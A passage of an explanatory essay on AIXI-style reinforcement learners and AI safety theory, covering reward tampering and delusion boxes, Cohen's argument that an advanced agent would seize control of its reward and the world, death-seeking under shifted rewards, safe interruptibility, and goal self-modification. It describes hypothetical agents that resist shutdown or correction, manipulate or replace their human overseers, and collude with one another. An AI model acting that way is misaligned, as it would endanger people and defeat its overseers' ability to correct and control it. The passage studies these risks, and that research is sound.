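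The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has no lasting use for the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, so it seeks observations it could not have predicted. A sequence that it wrote itself gives it no information about the inner environment.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. The inequality for the reward-maximising agent is close to a proof if one accepts that the agent has explored enough to give the box a high probability, but AIXI is not guaranteed to explore that much. For the knowledge-seeking agent, they argue only about a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Such an agent behaves as designed, but it is designed only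 to seek knowledge, so an owner who wanted the battery charged would have no obvious way to make it do that.

Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-maximising agent keeps its ability to reason and can still receive everything the environment sends apart from the reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's claim that agents of this kind will "behave like drug addicts" is therefore only partly right about it. The reward-maximising agent can alter its reward without changing its observations, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations and so blind themselves.

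An immortal agent whose reward is already fixed at 1 also has no reason to harm anyone, because every action on the inner environment is then worth the same. That changes when Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the program either stays as it is or becomes one that always sets the reward to 0. An optimal reward-maximising agent that knows its environment then acts exactly as if its only purpose were to keep its program intact. It still tampers with its reward, although Hutter had expected the danger of destruction to discourage this, and the danger gives it a reason to protect its program.

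### Replacing the people who give the reward

The delusion box sits next to the agent's sensors, but Daniel Dewey, in a 2011 paper that Muehlhauser and Hibbard summarise, looked at whatever generates the reward. He argued that AIXI-like agents will in general find those parts of their environment and modify them. If people give the rewards, the agent will try to replace those people with a mechanism that delivers reward more reliably.

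This goes beyond the manipulation and threats in Hutter's book, because a frightened supervisor might still sleep, fall ill or change their mind, while a machine that always sends the maximum reward would not. Dewey's agent is like the one in the battery example that spends ten steps on preparation, so it too needs a workable plan and a long horizon. Dewey took the problem as a reason to give up fixed reward signals in favour of "value learners", agents that treat their observations as evidence about preferences they don't yet know.

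### Two explanations of the same rewards

Hutter's later papers are less reassuring than his book. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) call an agent's short-circuiting of its reward signal an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) consider an AIXI whose operator enters its rewards on a keyboard. If a computer could simulate the world, AIXI's hypothesis class contains a program in which reward depends on the key pressed. They expect this hypothesis to come to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true. If AIXI could then take over the world and fix its reward at the maximum, they write, it "would find that policy and execute it".

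This argument has a gap, because another program in the class gives reward for finishing the task. As long as the operator presses the right key whenever the task is finished, and at no other time, both programs output the same percepts and Bayes's rule does not change their relative weights. The hypothesis about the key may therefore never dominate, even if it is true.

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne addressed this problem in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen explains their argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He first sets aside the difficulty of specifying what we want by imagining a magic box whose screen always shows, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera points at the screen, software reads the number from the image,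 and the agent receives that number as its reward.

The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. On the proximal model, it is the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two models fit the past equally well. An agent that trusts the distal model will try to improve the world, because only that raises the number on the box, whereas one that trusts the proximal model will try to control what the camera records.

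The agent can find out which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

A small calculation shows when this experiment is worth running. Suppose that honest work pays 0.6 a step, that the experiment costs one step's reward, and that an agent which confirms the proximal model can then collect 1 at every remaining step without any trouble. If it gives the proximal model a probability $p$ and has $n$ steps left afterwards, it expects to gain $0.4pn$ and lose 0.6, so the experiment pays when

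$$n>\frac{1.5}{p}.$$

If the proximal and distal programs are the only two candidates and the proximal one is ten bits longer, AIXI's prior gives it a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The experiment is then worthwhile for any agent with more than about 1,540 steps left. If the proximal program is 30 bits longer, the agent needs about 1.6 billion steps.

### The six assumptions

Cohen argues that once the agent knows that only the camera matters, its best plan is to take over the world and use all available resources to protect the number the camera sees. Even if it were almost certain of full reward, it would use more energy to become slightly more certain, because the formula does not penalize energy use. People need some of that energy to grow food. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely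 be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

The University of Oxford's summary of the work, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, mentions two assumptions behind this conclusion. Cohen lists six in the interview and, for most of them, gives cases in which they fail.

| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a fixed policy can do without working out a goal |
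| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents deliberately designed not to; Cohen has built one on paper |
| 3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one | Chess |
| 4. Experiments cost little compared with what the agent stands to gain | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| 5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward | Agents whose actions cannot affect anything outside a sealed room |
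| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any game it is possible to win | Cohen gives no exception |

AIXI meets the first two by definition, because it uses a universal mixture and maximises over future actions. The dispute about AIXI is therefore over the other four, which depend on the universal machine, the horizon and the outside world.

The argument depends most on the third assumption. In chess, the distal model is a short program containing the rules of the game, while the proximal model also has to describe a planet with a computer on it that runs the game. Cohen thinks a chess-playing agent would rightly never test the proximal model. But an agent that does varied work in the real world needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. If he is right, the useful, general agents are also the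 most likely to consider tampering. He doesn't estimate how many bits separate the two models, and the step counts above show how much the result depends on that number.

### Objections and replies

The interviewers asked why the designers couldn't just tell the agent in words to make the world better. Cohen answered that nobody has shown how to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing actions that does what the sentence means, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. But information about the goal has to reach the agent through some physical channel, which the agent can interfere with.

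They also suggested demonstrating the tampering in training. The designers could hold paper in front of the camera themselves and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the proximal model needs only a small change to fit these demonstrations, becoming "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button". That makes it a little longer. He allowed that many such measures together might make the proximal model so much longer than the distal model that the agent would ignore it, and he would like someone to find out whether they would. This objection seems the most promising because it directly challenges the third assumption.

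Another suggestion was that the agent would find it much easier to overwrite the reward stored in its own memory than to conquer the world. Cohen agreed that it might do so, but said it would also have to secure the computer, because otherwise someone would notice and switch it off the next day. He concluded that an agent too weak to take over would be foolish to tamper at all, since it would be caught. That assumes the agent can estimate its chances well. The quick tamperer in the battery example knows that its reward will soon end, but goes ahead because it discounts the future so steeply.

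One possible remedy is to give the agent a short horizon. Cohen doubts that an agent concerned only with the next hour would attempt anything on a global scale. He adds that if a clock marks the end of the hour, the agent may be able to break it, so the designers have to ask how long that would take rather than how long it would take to seize power.

Cohen thinks several such agents would be more likely to cooperate than to keep one another in check. He argues that guardian agents that also maximise reward would tamper with their own reward if they could, so a more advanced agent could offer them full reward for ever in return for not interfering. Two equally capable agents could make a similar deal, because a single defence system can protect both reward signals. When an interviewer proposed giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other's, Cohen replied that the balance would collapse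 as soon as either gained an advantage, for instance because people stopped trusting its rival. This part of his case is weaker than the rest, because he doesn't explain why the guardians would believe that a much cleverer agent will keep its promise once it no longer needs them.

Researchers also disagree about whether systems trained with reward come to pursue it, but AIXI isn't trained in that sense, and its formula explicitly includes the reward.

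### Training the agent not to tamper

Some specialists on AIXI are more hopeful about controlling it. One of three who commented anonymously on an online critique of the model accepted that AIXI might learn that hacking its reward signal was the best way to maximise it. But the specialist argued that the designers control the signal at first, so they can give very low rewards whenever the agent starts to investigate such hacking, and can deceive it if necessary, as adults do when they teach children.

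This could work because AIXI explores no more than it judges worthwhile. As a result, it isn't guaranteed to eventually do nearly as well as possible in every environment. Most theorists would count this as a defect, but the specialist called it "a blessing". The designers could try to get AIXI to settle on a view of the world that fits everything it observes, but that it would discover to be wrong if it acted differently. The two-button agent in the first section can end up with such a view. The specialist suggested that AIXI might be easier to raise than a human teenager, who experiments more than is rational, and that variants of AIXI designed to explore more would be much harder to control.

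Punishment increases the reward the agent loses by running Cohen's experiment. If each attempt loses it 1,000 steps of ordinary reward instead of one, and $p$ is about 1 in 1,000, the experiment is worth running only when more than about 1.5 million steps remain. But the punishments don't contradict the proximal model. It only has to include the fact that operators cut the reward when they catch the agent interfering, much as it could allow for the button. The specialist admitted that keeping up this kind of control over long periods might be very hard in practice. For any fixed punishment and any fixed probability above zero, the agent does better to run the experiment if the horizon is long enough.

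## Would it avoid death, resist interruption or change its own goals?

An agent that has rigged its own reward benefits only while it is running, so Cohen expects it to secure its computer against anyone who might switch it off. Proving this for AIXI requires a formal definition of being switched off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes one based on the semimeasure loss, the amount by which the probabilities in AIXI's forecasts sum to less than one.

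### Death as missing probability

For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the loss is

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e\nu(e\mid ha).$$

Martin and colleagues read this loss as the probability that the agent dies at that step. A policy chooses actions only after histories that end in a percept, so if no percept comes, the agent never acts again. A machine that someone stops overnight and restarts in the morning has not died in this sense, because its next percept still arrives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the loss more neutrally, as the probability that the sequence ends there. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider it just as natural to treat the loss as ignorance.

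An agent that maximises expected reward values death of this kind exactly as it would value being stuck for ever in a state with a reward of 0 at every step. To prove this, Martin and colleagues add an extra percept with a reward of 0 to the environment and give it the missing probability, so that the forecasts sum to one. Once this percept appears, it repeats for ever. The old histories keep their probabilities and the new ones add only zeros, so the value of every policy stays the same. AIXI therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, even though no designer chose that value.

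On the usual scale from 0 to 1, no reward is worse than 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the scale runs from −1 to 0, and death, still worth 0, is now the best outcome available. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant makes no difference because every policy loses the same amount. Here a policy loses the constant only at steps the agent lives to see. Let $S^\pi$ be the share of the future, weighted by the discount, that the agent expects to live through under policy $\pi$. Subtracting $c$ from every reward then changes the value of the policy from $V^\pi$ to

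$$V^\pi-c\,S^\pi,$$

so the policies that keep the agent alive longest lose the most.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 has three options. A safe job gives a reward of 0.6 at every step for ever. A dangerous job gives 0.9 but has a 5 per cent chance of killing the agent at each step, before the agent receives that step's reward, which makes $S^\pi$ about 0.487. A switch kills the agent at once.

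| Reward scale | Safe job | Dangerous job | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.438 | 0 | Safe job |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.195 | 0 | Dangerous job |
| −1 to 0 | −0.400 | −0.049 | 0 | Switch |

The theorems are narrower than this example. They cover an agent that already knows its environment and has an action that brings certain, immediate death. The agent avoids that action if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, and takes it if rewards are always negative. A designer can remove this effect by rescaling the forecast probabilities to sum to one, or by adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts with all the others.

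How an agent values a future in which it dies depends even on how the total reward is written. Hutter's one-line formula counts only programs that print a percept at every step through the last. If an agent planning over ten steps would earn 1 at each of the first nine and then die, the formula leaves out those nine rewards, whereas Martin and colleagues count them.

### Does almost every goal favour survival?

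Writers on AI risk often make the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation, since it can't pursue the goal once switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that survival may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. The agent with negative rewards is a simpler counterexample, because it has a single goal and survival works against it.

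*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a more mathematical version of the argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They consider many possible reward functions and show that policies which are optimal on average tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown closes off every other option. This result still allows a particular agent, with a particular reward scale, to prefer being shut down. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that avoiding shutdown leads agents to gather resources at others' expense, but they give little argument for this. Elliott Thornley's theorems, summarised in *The Law of Stop* (2026), show that under seemingly modest conditions an agent will often give something up to prevent someone from pressing the shutdown button, or to get someone to press it.

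Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using an agent that seeks death. It would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further, and nobody would have to specify in advance which level of ability was dangerous. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops a similar idea, in which the system's main goal is its own shutdown, and a system too weak to achieve that does useful work instead, as its secondary goal.

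The reward shift makes the agent seek its own destruction, but does not ensure that it does so without causing harm. If the easiest way to be destroyed is to frighten people into doing it, the agent has a reason to frighten them. Conitzer acknowledges that an agent unable to shut itself down may gather power in order to do so, and therefore requires that any ability that could bring the agent dangerous power should first let it shut itself down. Martin and colleagues likewise call a safe means of self-destruction a significant design challenge.

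### Confidence that grows with survival

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate how likely it is to die. For any risky environment $\mu$ there is a safe twin $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which rescales the forecasts of $\mu$ to sum to one and so never kills the agent. Martin and colleagues prove that the weight of $\mu$ relative to its twin can only fall or stay level while the agent survives, because only the agent's death would favour $\mu$, and the agent can't learn from that. Each time the agent survives a step on which $\mu$ gave it a 5 per cent chance of dying, the ratio is multiplied by 0.95.

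In the dangerous job example, rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that the job has a 5 per cent chance of killing it at each step, and gives the other 10 per cent to the job being harmless, it values the job at about 0.485. It therefore prefers the safe job, which is worth 0.6. But if the safe job is unavailable for 31 steps, the agent may survive the dangerous one, as about one in five would if the danger is real. Its belief in the danger will then have fallen just below 65 per cent, and it will keep the dangerous job even after the safe one becomes available again.

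The agent's reasoning is sound. If nine in ten agents of this kind really faced the deadly version, just under 65 per cent of those still alive after 31 steps would be in it, which matches the probability each of them assigns to being there. But those in the deadly version have become less cautious while the danger has stayed the same. An operator might take a long record of survival as a sign that the agent has learnt to avoid risks, when it may in fact have become more willing to take them.

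Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero in the limit, however risky the true environment is. If the real risk is a constant 5 per cent a step, no agent survives for ever, so AIXI's steady loss of caution while it survives matters more in practice than the limit.

An agent's survival gives it no reason to think that dangers it has never risked are any safer. For example, an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets the same percepts whether or not the jump would kill it. AIXI can therefore become certain that it will go on living while still believing that an action it never takes could kill it.

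### Interruption as an imposed policy

A person who presses a stop button often wants the machine to carry on later. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study this case, assuming that the designer has specified the reward correctly. They describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. On half its trips outside it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. The average trip is therefore worth 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay inside even though its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

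Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make interruptions part of the agent instead of its surroundings. While an interruption lasts, the agent has to follow a different policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "stop moving". If $\pi$ is its own policy, the probability that it takes action $a$ after history $h$ becomes

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

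Here $I(h)$ is 1 if the operator is pressing the button and 0 if not (values in between are also possible), and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys at step $t$. $\theta_t$ can't be 1 from the start, because constant interruptions might prevent the agent from ever exploring what it needs to learn.

A policy is safely interruptible if it learns to behave as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. More exactly, for every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, there must be some schedule on which $\theta_t$ rises to 1 and the value of the agent's own policy still approaches the best value available to an agent that is never interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong measure both values from the situations the interrupted agent reaches. In the strong version the gap between the values goes to zero, and in the weak version only its average over time does.

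An agent that plans for interruptions can fail this test. In one of their examples, the agent can stay in its first state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a second state for a reward of 1. It can keep getting 1 per step there, but an interruption would force it to take an action with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth $0.9/(1-0.5)=1.8$. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if the agent obeys at least half of them. An agent that accounts for interruptions when maximising its reward therefore never enters the second state, so its operator never gets to interrupt it.

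Among ordinary learning algorithms, the result depends on which next action enters the calculation. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. It makes no difference if an operator then forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, including a forced one, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. A variant they call Safe-Sarsa passes because it replaces the forced action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy. These proofs assume a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action despite the interruptions.

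Like Q-learning, AIXI takes past actions as given and plans as if it will choose every future one. If the history records the forced action, there is no discrepancy to explain, so AIXI learns nothing about the interruption. If the history instead records the action AIXI tried to send, the override looks like part of the environment, and AIXI has the same reason to avoid the button as the robot has to avoid the rain. Orseau and Armstrong reject AIXI as a candidate on other grounds, because it explores too little to be guaranteed to meet even the weak version.

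They turn instead to a universal agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011. It takes the first program on a fixed list that fits its history and follows the best policy for that program, but now and then it spends a stretch of steps acting at random. Orseau and Armstrong make these random stretches more frequent, so that the chance of starting one at step $t$ falls roughly as $1/(2\sqrt t)$, and let each last about $\log t$ steps. They then prove that the agent is safely interruptible, in the weak sense, in every deterministic computable environment, with

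$$\theta_t=1-\frac{1}{\log(t+1)}.$$

This refutes the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must learn to resist interruption. But the schedule is very slow. At the millionth step the agent still ignores the button about one time in 14, and it doesn't reach 99 per cent obedience until about step $2.7\times10^{43}$. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether obedience could rise faster. Acting at random is also dangerous in environments with traps. The definition doesn't account for this danger, because it compares an agent that has already ruined its prospects only with the best that any agent could do from that position.

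Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* treats the problem as one part of corrigibility, the aim of building an agent that lets people correct their mistakes in designing it. An agent that expects no more interruptions has no reason to disable the button, and no reason to protect the button if it is in the way of the agent's work. It also will not prepare for a shutdown scheduled for two in the morning. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled shutdowns may need a completely different solution.

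### Three ways to judge a change of goals

So far the agent has been unable to rewrite itself. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) gives agents modelled on AIXI that ability and introduces the Simpleton Gambit. The gambit offers an agent more reward than it could ever get otherwise if it turns itself into a program that only repeats some default action. A reward-maximising agent accepts if it trusts the offer. If refusing gives a reward of 0.6, accepting a genuine offer gives 1 and accepting a false one gives 0, the agent accepts when it is more than 60 per cent sure the offer is genuine. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* points out, an agent that accepts a false offer can no longer do anything about it.

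Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider changes to the goal itself. They replace reward with a utility function $u$, which scores histories between 0 and 1. AIXI is the special case in which the score is the latest reward. At each step the agent takes an action in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It can evaluate such a choice in three ways. Let $t$ be the present and $k$ the step under consideration, and let $h'$ be the history after that step's action and percept:

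$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q^{\text{he},\pi}=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{k+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q_t^{\text{re}}=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h')\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but recognises that the modified policy $\pi_{k+1}$ will choose its later actions.

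Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a bug that lets a typed command replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To add numbers to their example, suppose each step is a whole game and the program wins 80 per cent of its games, has a discount factor of 0.99, and loses every later game if it stops trying to win. The comparison below scales values between 0 and 1.

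| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.008 | Keeps it |

The 0.008 comes from the one game the program still plays properly. AIXI is closest to the ignorant agent because its formula leaves out self-modification. Such an agent may damage itself by accident because it predicts no loss from doing so.

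The hedonistic agent might become very hard to switch off, or it might be indifferent to being switched off. Everitt and colleagues don't specify which would happen when, but the earlier result about death suggests that it depends on how death is modelled. If death is missing probability, and so worth 0, an agent whose utility is always 1 while it lives will want to live as long as possible. If death is an ordinary percept, the new utility function assigns it 1 as well, so the agent is indifferent. For agents that must survive to enjoy a delusion, Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as possible ways to stay safe.

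Only the realistic agent reliably preserves its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function in all situations that actually arise. If a modification would make the agent act worse after some possible percept, that lowers the modification's value now, so the agent doesn't choose it. They concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the same original utility function. The hedonistic result is more informative. It holds even if the hedonistic agent correctly foresees which policy will choose its later actions, in which case it differs from the realistic agent only in the subscript on $u$. That difference is enough to make it erase its goal instead of protecting it, just as subtracting a constant from the reward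 made an agent seek death instead of avoiding it. Great intelligence alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent will avoid death or protect its goal.

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they know exactly what each modification will do. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how hard that is for an agent that relies on formal proof to reason about later versions of itself. In the paper's procrastination paradox, each version puts off an important task because it can prove that a later version will do it, so the task never gets done. Keeping its goal also doesn't prevent an agent from tampering with its reward. For example, a realistic chess program may leave its utility function alone and still alter the chessboard software to report a win.

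Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to keep its goals. In Everitt and colleagues' model, this depends on the agent using the realistic value function, which they point out has a drawback. If the designers specified the goal wrongly and try to replace it, the agent will resist. Suppose the owners of the chess program want it to win only half its games, so that beginners don't give up. Judged by its present goal, switching to the new goal is worth about 0.5 and keeping the old one is worth 0.8, so the program will resist whenever doing so lowers that value by less than the difference. This resistance is inferred from the value function. The theorem doesn't cover it, because in their model only the agent can change its utility function.

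A realistic agent may also remove its own exploration, since acting at random usually lowers expected utility. Orseau and Armstrong's universal agent is safely interruptible only if it explores at random, and obeying the interruption button can also reduce its reward. If it could rewrite itself and judged the results realistically, it would have a reason to remove both its exploration and its obedience to the button.

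## Can it learn that it is part of the world it acts on?

The chess program in Everitt and colleagues' model can replace its own goal because the model includes goal replacement among the program's actions. AIXI's formula includes no such action. AIXI can learn about the computer it runs on only from its percepts, and its critics think there are facts about itself that it can never learn this way.

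In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the difficulty by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only on its screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every possible game in his head, is uncertain only about which one he is playing, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, is smaller than the world she needs to understand, and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. AIXI is a formal model of a dualistic agent like Alexei, but any machine people build will be an embedded agent like Emmy.

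### The anvil

In the best-known version of the objection, an AIXI running on a real computer might drop an anvil on that computer to see what happens. The formula maximises over AIXI's action at every remaining step, including those after the anvil lands. No program in the mixture contains AIXI's own computation, so none can predict that this computation will stop or go wrong.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI set out the argument, much of it Yudkowsky's, in the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*. He suggests that what AIXI expects to happen after the impact would depend on what it has observed before. If it has only ever seen a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If dirt has often obscured its camera's view, it may expect to see better once the camera is gone. It might also expect to lift heavier objects without its clumsy body in the way.

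The anonymous specialist who compared training AIXI to bringing up a child rejected the argument. The specialist agreed that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but thought the same was true of people. To avoid the anvil, AIXI only has to predict its percepts, and receiving no more percepts is not really different from receiving a black picture with the lowest reward forever. Some programs in AIXI's hypothesis class print that picture and reward forever after an anvil falls. Others stop printing, which Martin and colleagues interpret as death. So Bensinger goes too far when he writes that AIXI implicitly knows it can't die.

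His better argument is about probability. An instruction to halt makes a program longer, and nothing in AIXI's past favours the longer program. The simplest program that fits the past therefore predicts that percepts will continue.

Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.6 per step, has 1,000 steps left, and can gain one extra unit of reward by tipping over a shelf. An anvil on the shelf will then smash AIXI's computer. The simplest program predicts that AIXI's rewards will continue as before. Another program, ten bits longer, predicts a reward of 0 from then on. If these are the only two candidates, AIXI assigns a probability of 1 in 1,025 to losing all later reward, an expected loss of about 0.59. The expected gain is 1, so it tips the shelf over. With more than about 1,700 steps left, it would leave the shelf alone.

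AIXI would drop the anvil on itself out of curiosity only if it expected that something better might follow, such as a reward of 1 at every step, and considered this outcome more than one and a half times as likely as ruin. A program that prints zeros for ever need not be longer than one that prints high rewards, so whether AIXI would eagerly smash itself, as it is popularly pictured, depends on the universal machine. It follows more easily from the formula that AIXI would be careless about an anvil that happens to be in the way.

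In Bensinger's dialogue, a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia proposes several remedies, including a scanner that reads the computer's transistors and feeds the result to AIXI as part of its percepts. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output, but the formula would still assume that AIXI chooses every later action.

Xia also suggests lowering the reward whenever AIXI starts to lift an anvil. Bensinger objects that this teaches AIXI what its programmers consider deadly, which may leave out unfamiliar dangers. Small punishments also wouldn't deter an agent that suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. The loss would have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still receive. With rewards between 0 and 1, the operators could impose such a loss only by holding the reward at 0 for the rest of AIXI's life.

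Xia's oddest proposal is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger thinks that this false belief would distort AIXI's other beliefs, or that AIXI would drop it after testing it.

The specialist pointed out that any learner may fail to discover a danger before it is too late. Bensinger answered that people can learn from the deaths of others because they recognize that they are the same kind of thing. AIXI has no hypothesis that places it in such a class. One reader proposed letting several computable versions of AIXI see themselves in mirrors and read one another's percepts. If an anvil then crushed one of them, the rest would receive garbage from it and might predict the same for themselves. This could work, since a program can describe a regularity that covers several streams of percepts, but people don't need such equipment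 to learn the same lesson.

### Learning from a disobedient arm

The specialist gave a separate answer for damage that leaves AIXI running. Suppose that from step 718 onwards a fault in the chip gives action $a_1$ the effect of $a_2$. AIXI will believe that it took $a_1$ but see its right arm stretch out instead of its left. AIXI can learn this as it would any other environment, with an unusual rule that starts at step 718.

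Wyeth later wrote this down in general form. Let $f$ be a rule that turns each action $a_i$ that the agent selects into the action $a'_i$ that its body performs. If $\mu$ is the outside world, the agent in effect faces the environment

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i},a_i,e_{<i}).$$

If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, then $\mu_f$ is too, so it belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. Smashing the computer corresponds to an $f$ whose output does not depend on the selected action from some step onwards.

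Whether AIXI ever gives such an environment much weight depends on how it remembers its actions. Hutter had always told Wyeth that AIXI would not drop the anvil, since people believed in immaterial souls for centuries and mostly managed well. Wyeth disagreed for some time, until they found that they were using different definitions of how AIXI behaves after an action it would not have chosen.

Suppose AIXI selects "left" ten times in a row, but on the fourth and seventh occasions engineers cool part of its chip, which makes the arm move right. If AIXI's history records the actions its body performed, the history contains eight lefts and two rights. The arm's movement matches the record every time, so AIXI has no mismatch to explain. Wyeth compares AIXI to a player who takes over the controller from a friend who has been playing badly. The player learns nothing about the rules of the game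 from the friend's mistakes.

Wyeth's alternative is to discard the recorded actions and recalculate, from the percepts alone, what AIXI would have chosen at each step. The recalculated history contains ten lefts, but the camera shows the arm moving right twice, both times when the chip was cold. This refutes the hypothesis that the arm always makes the move AIXI chooses. AIXI then gives more weight to programs in which the chip's temperature matters, and with enough such experiments it could work out that crushing the chip would permanently end its control of the arm.

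Wyeth proves that an agent $\pi_{\text{off}}$ that recalculates in this way, and whose actions are then corrupted by $f$, does exactly as well in $\mu$ as an uncorrupted AIXI does in $\mu_f$:

$$V_\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\text{AIXI}}.$$

He takes this to mean that the agent handles computable corruption optimally. That slightly overstates the result, because AIXI still has to learn $f$ and may die while learning it. The argument from the theorem to the anvil is informal and relies on engineers tampering harmlessly with the chip before they give the agent powerful limbs.

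The remedy also has a drawback, because recording the forced action kept AIXI from learning about a stop button. An agent that recalculates its choices will notice that the button overrides them, and may learn to avoid the button for the same reason that it avoids the anvil.

One reader questioned the comparison with people, because those born unable to feel pain often injure themselves severely. Pain may therefore do more than beliefs about the body to keep people alive. Wyeth agreed that some equivalent of pain would be wise. Engineers could connect sensors on the robot's body to its reward, and AIXI would learn to avoid bad readings long before it knew what they meant.

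These replies show that AIXI can represent its death and can learn about damage, at least in Wyeth's version, but it still can't represent an improvement to itself. A program can describe what a damaged chip will do, because the chip follows a computable rule, but no program can describe a successor that is itself AIXI. Computable approximations have a similar problem, because an agent can't work out in detail what a much more capable version of itself would do. Wyeth accepts that upgrades may be harder to understand than damage. He also concedes that his agent can learn about its own embodiment only when something interferes with its actions, so it might never infer from seeing other computers that it is one itself.

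### Code that others can read

An embedded agent also affects the world by computing. In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares illustrates this with two games for AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI.

The first game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots run on simple register machines. A robot called Rob has cargo worth \$1, and a robot called Omega has cargo worth \$100. Omega will drop its cargo on the third of five steps if Rob drops his at the same time. Omega can't simulate Rob, so it reads the first eight registers of his machine and checks that they contain a short program that will drop the cargo and then wait. A few lines of fixed code can win this game, but AIXItl never wins, however often it plays, because it controls only its output register and the other registers hold AIXItl itself.

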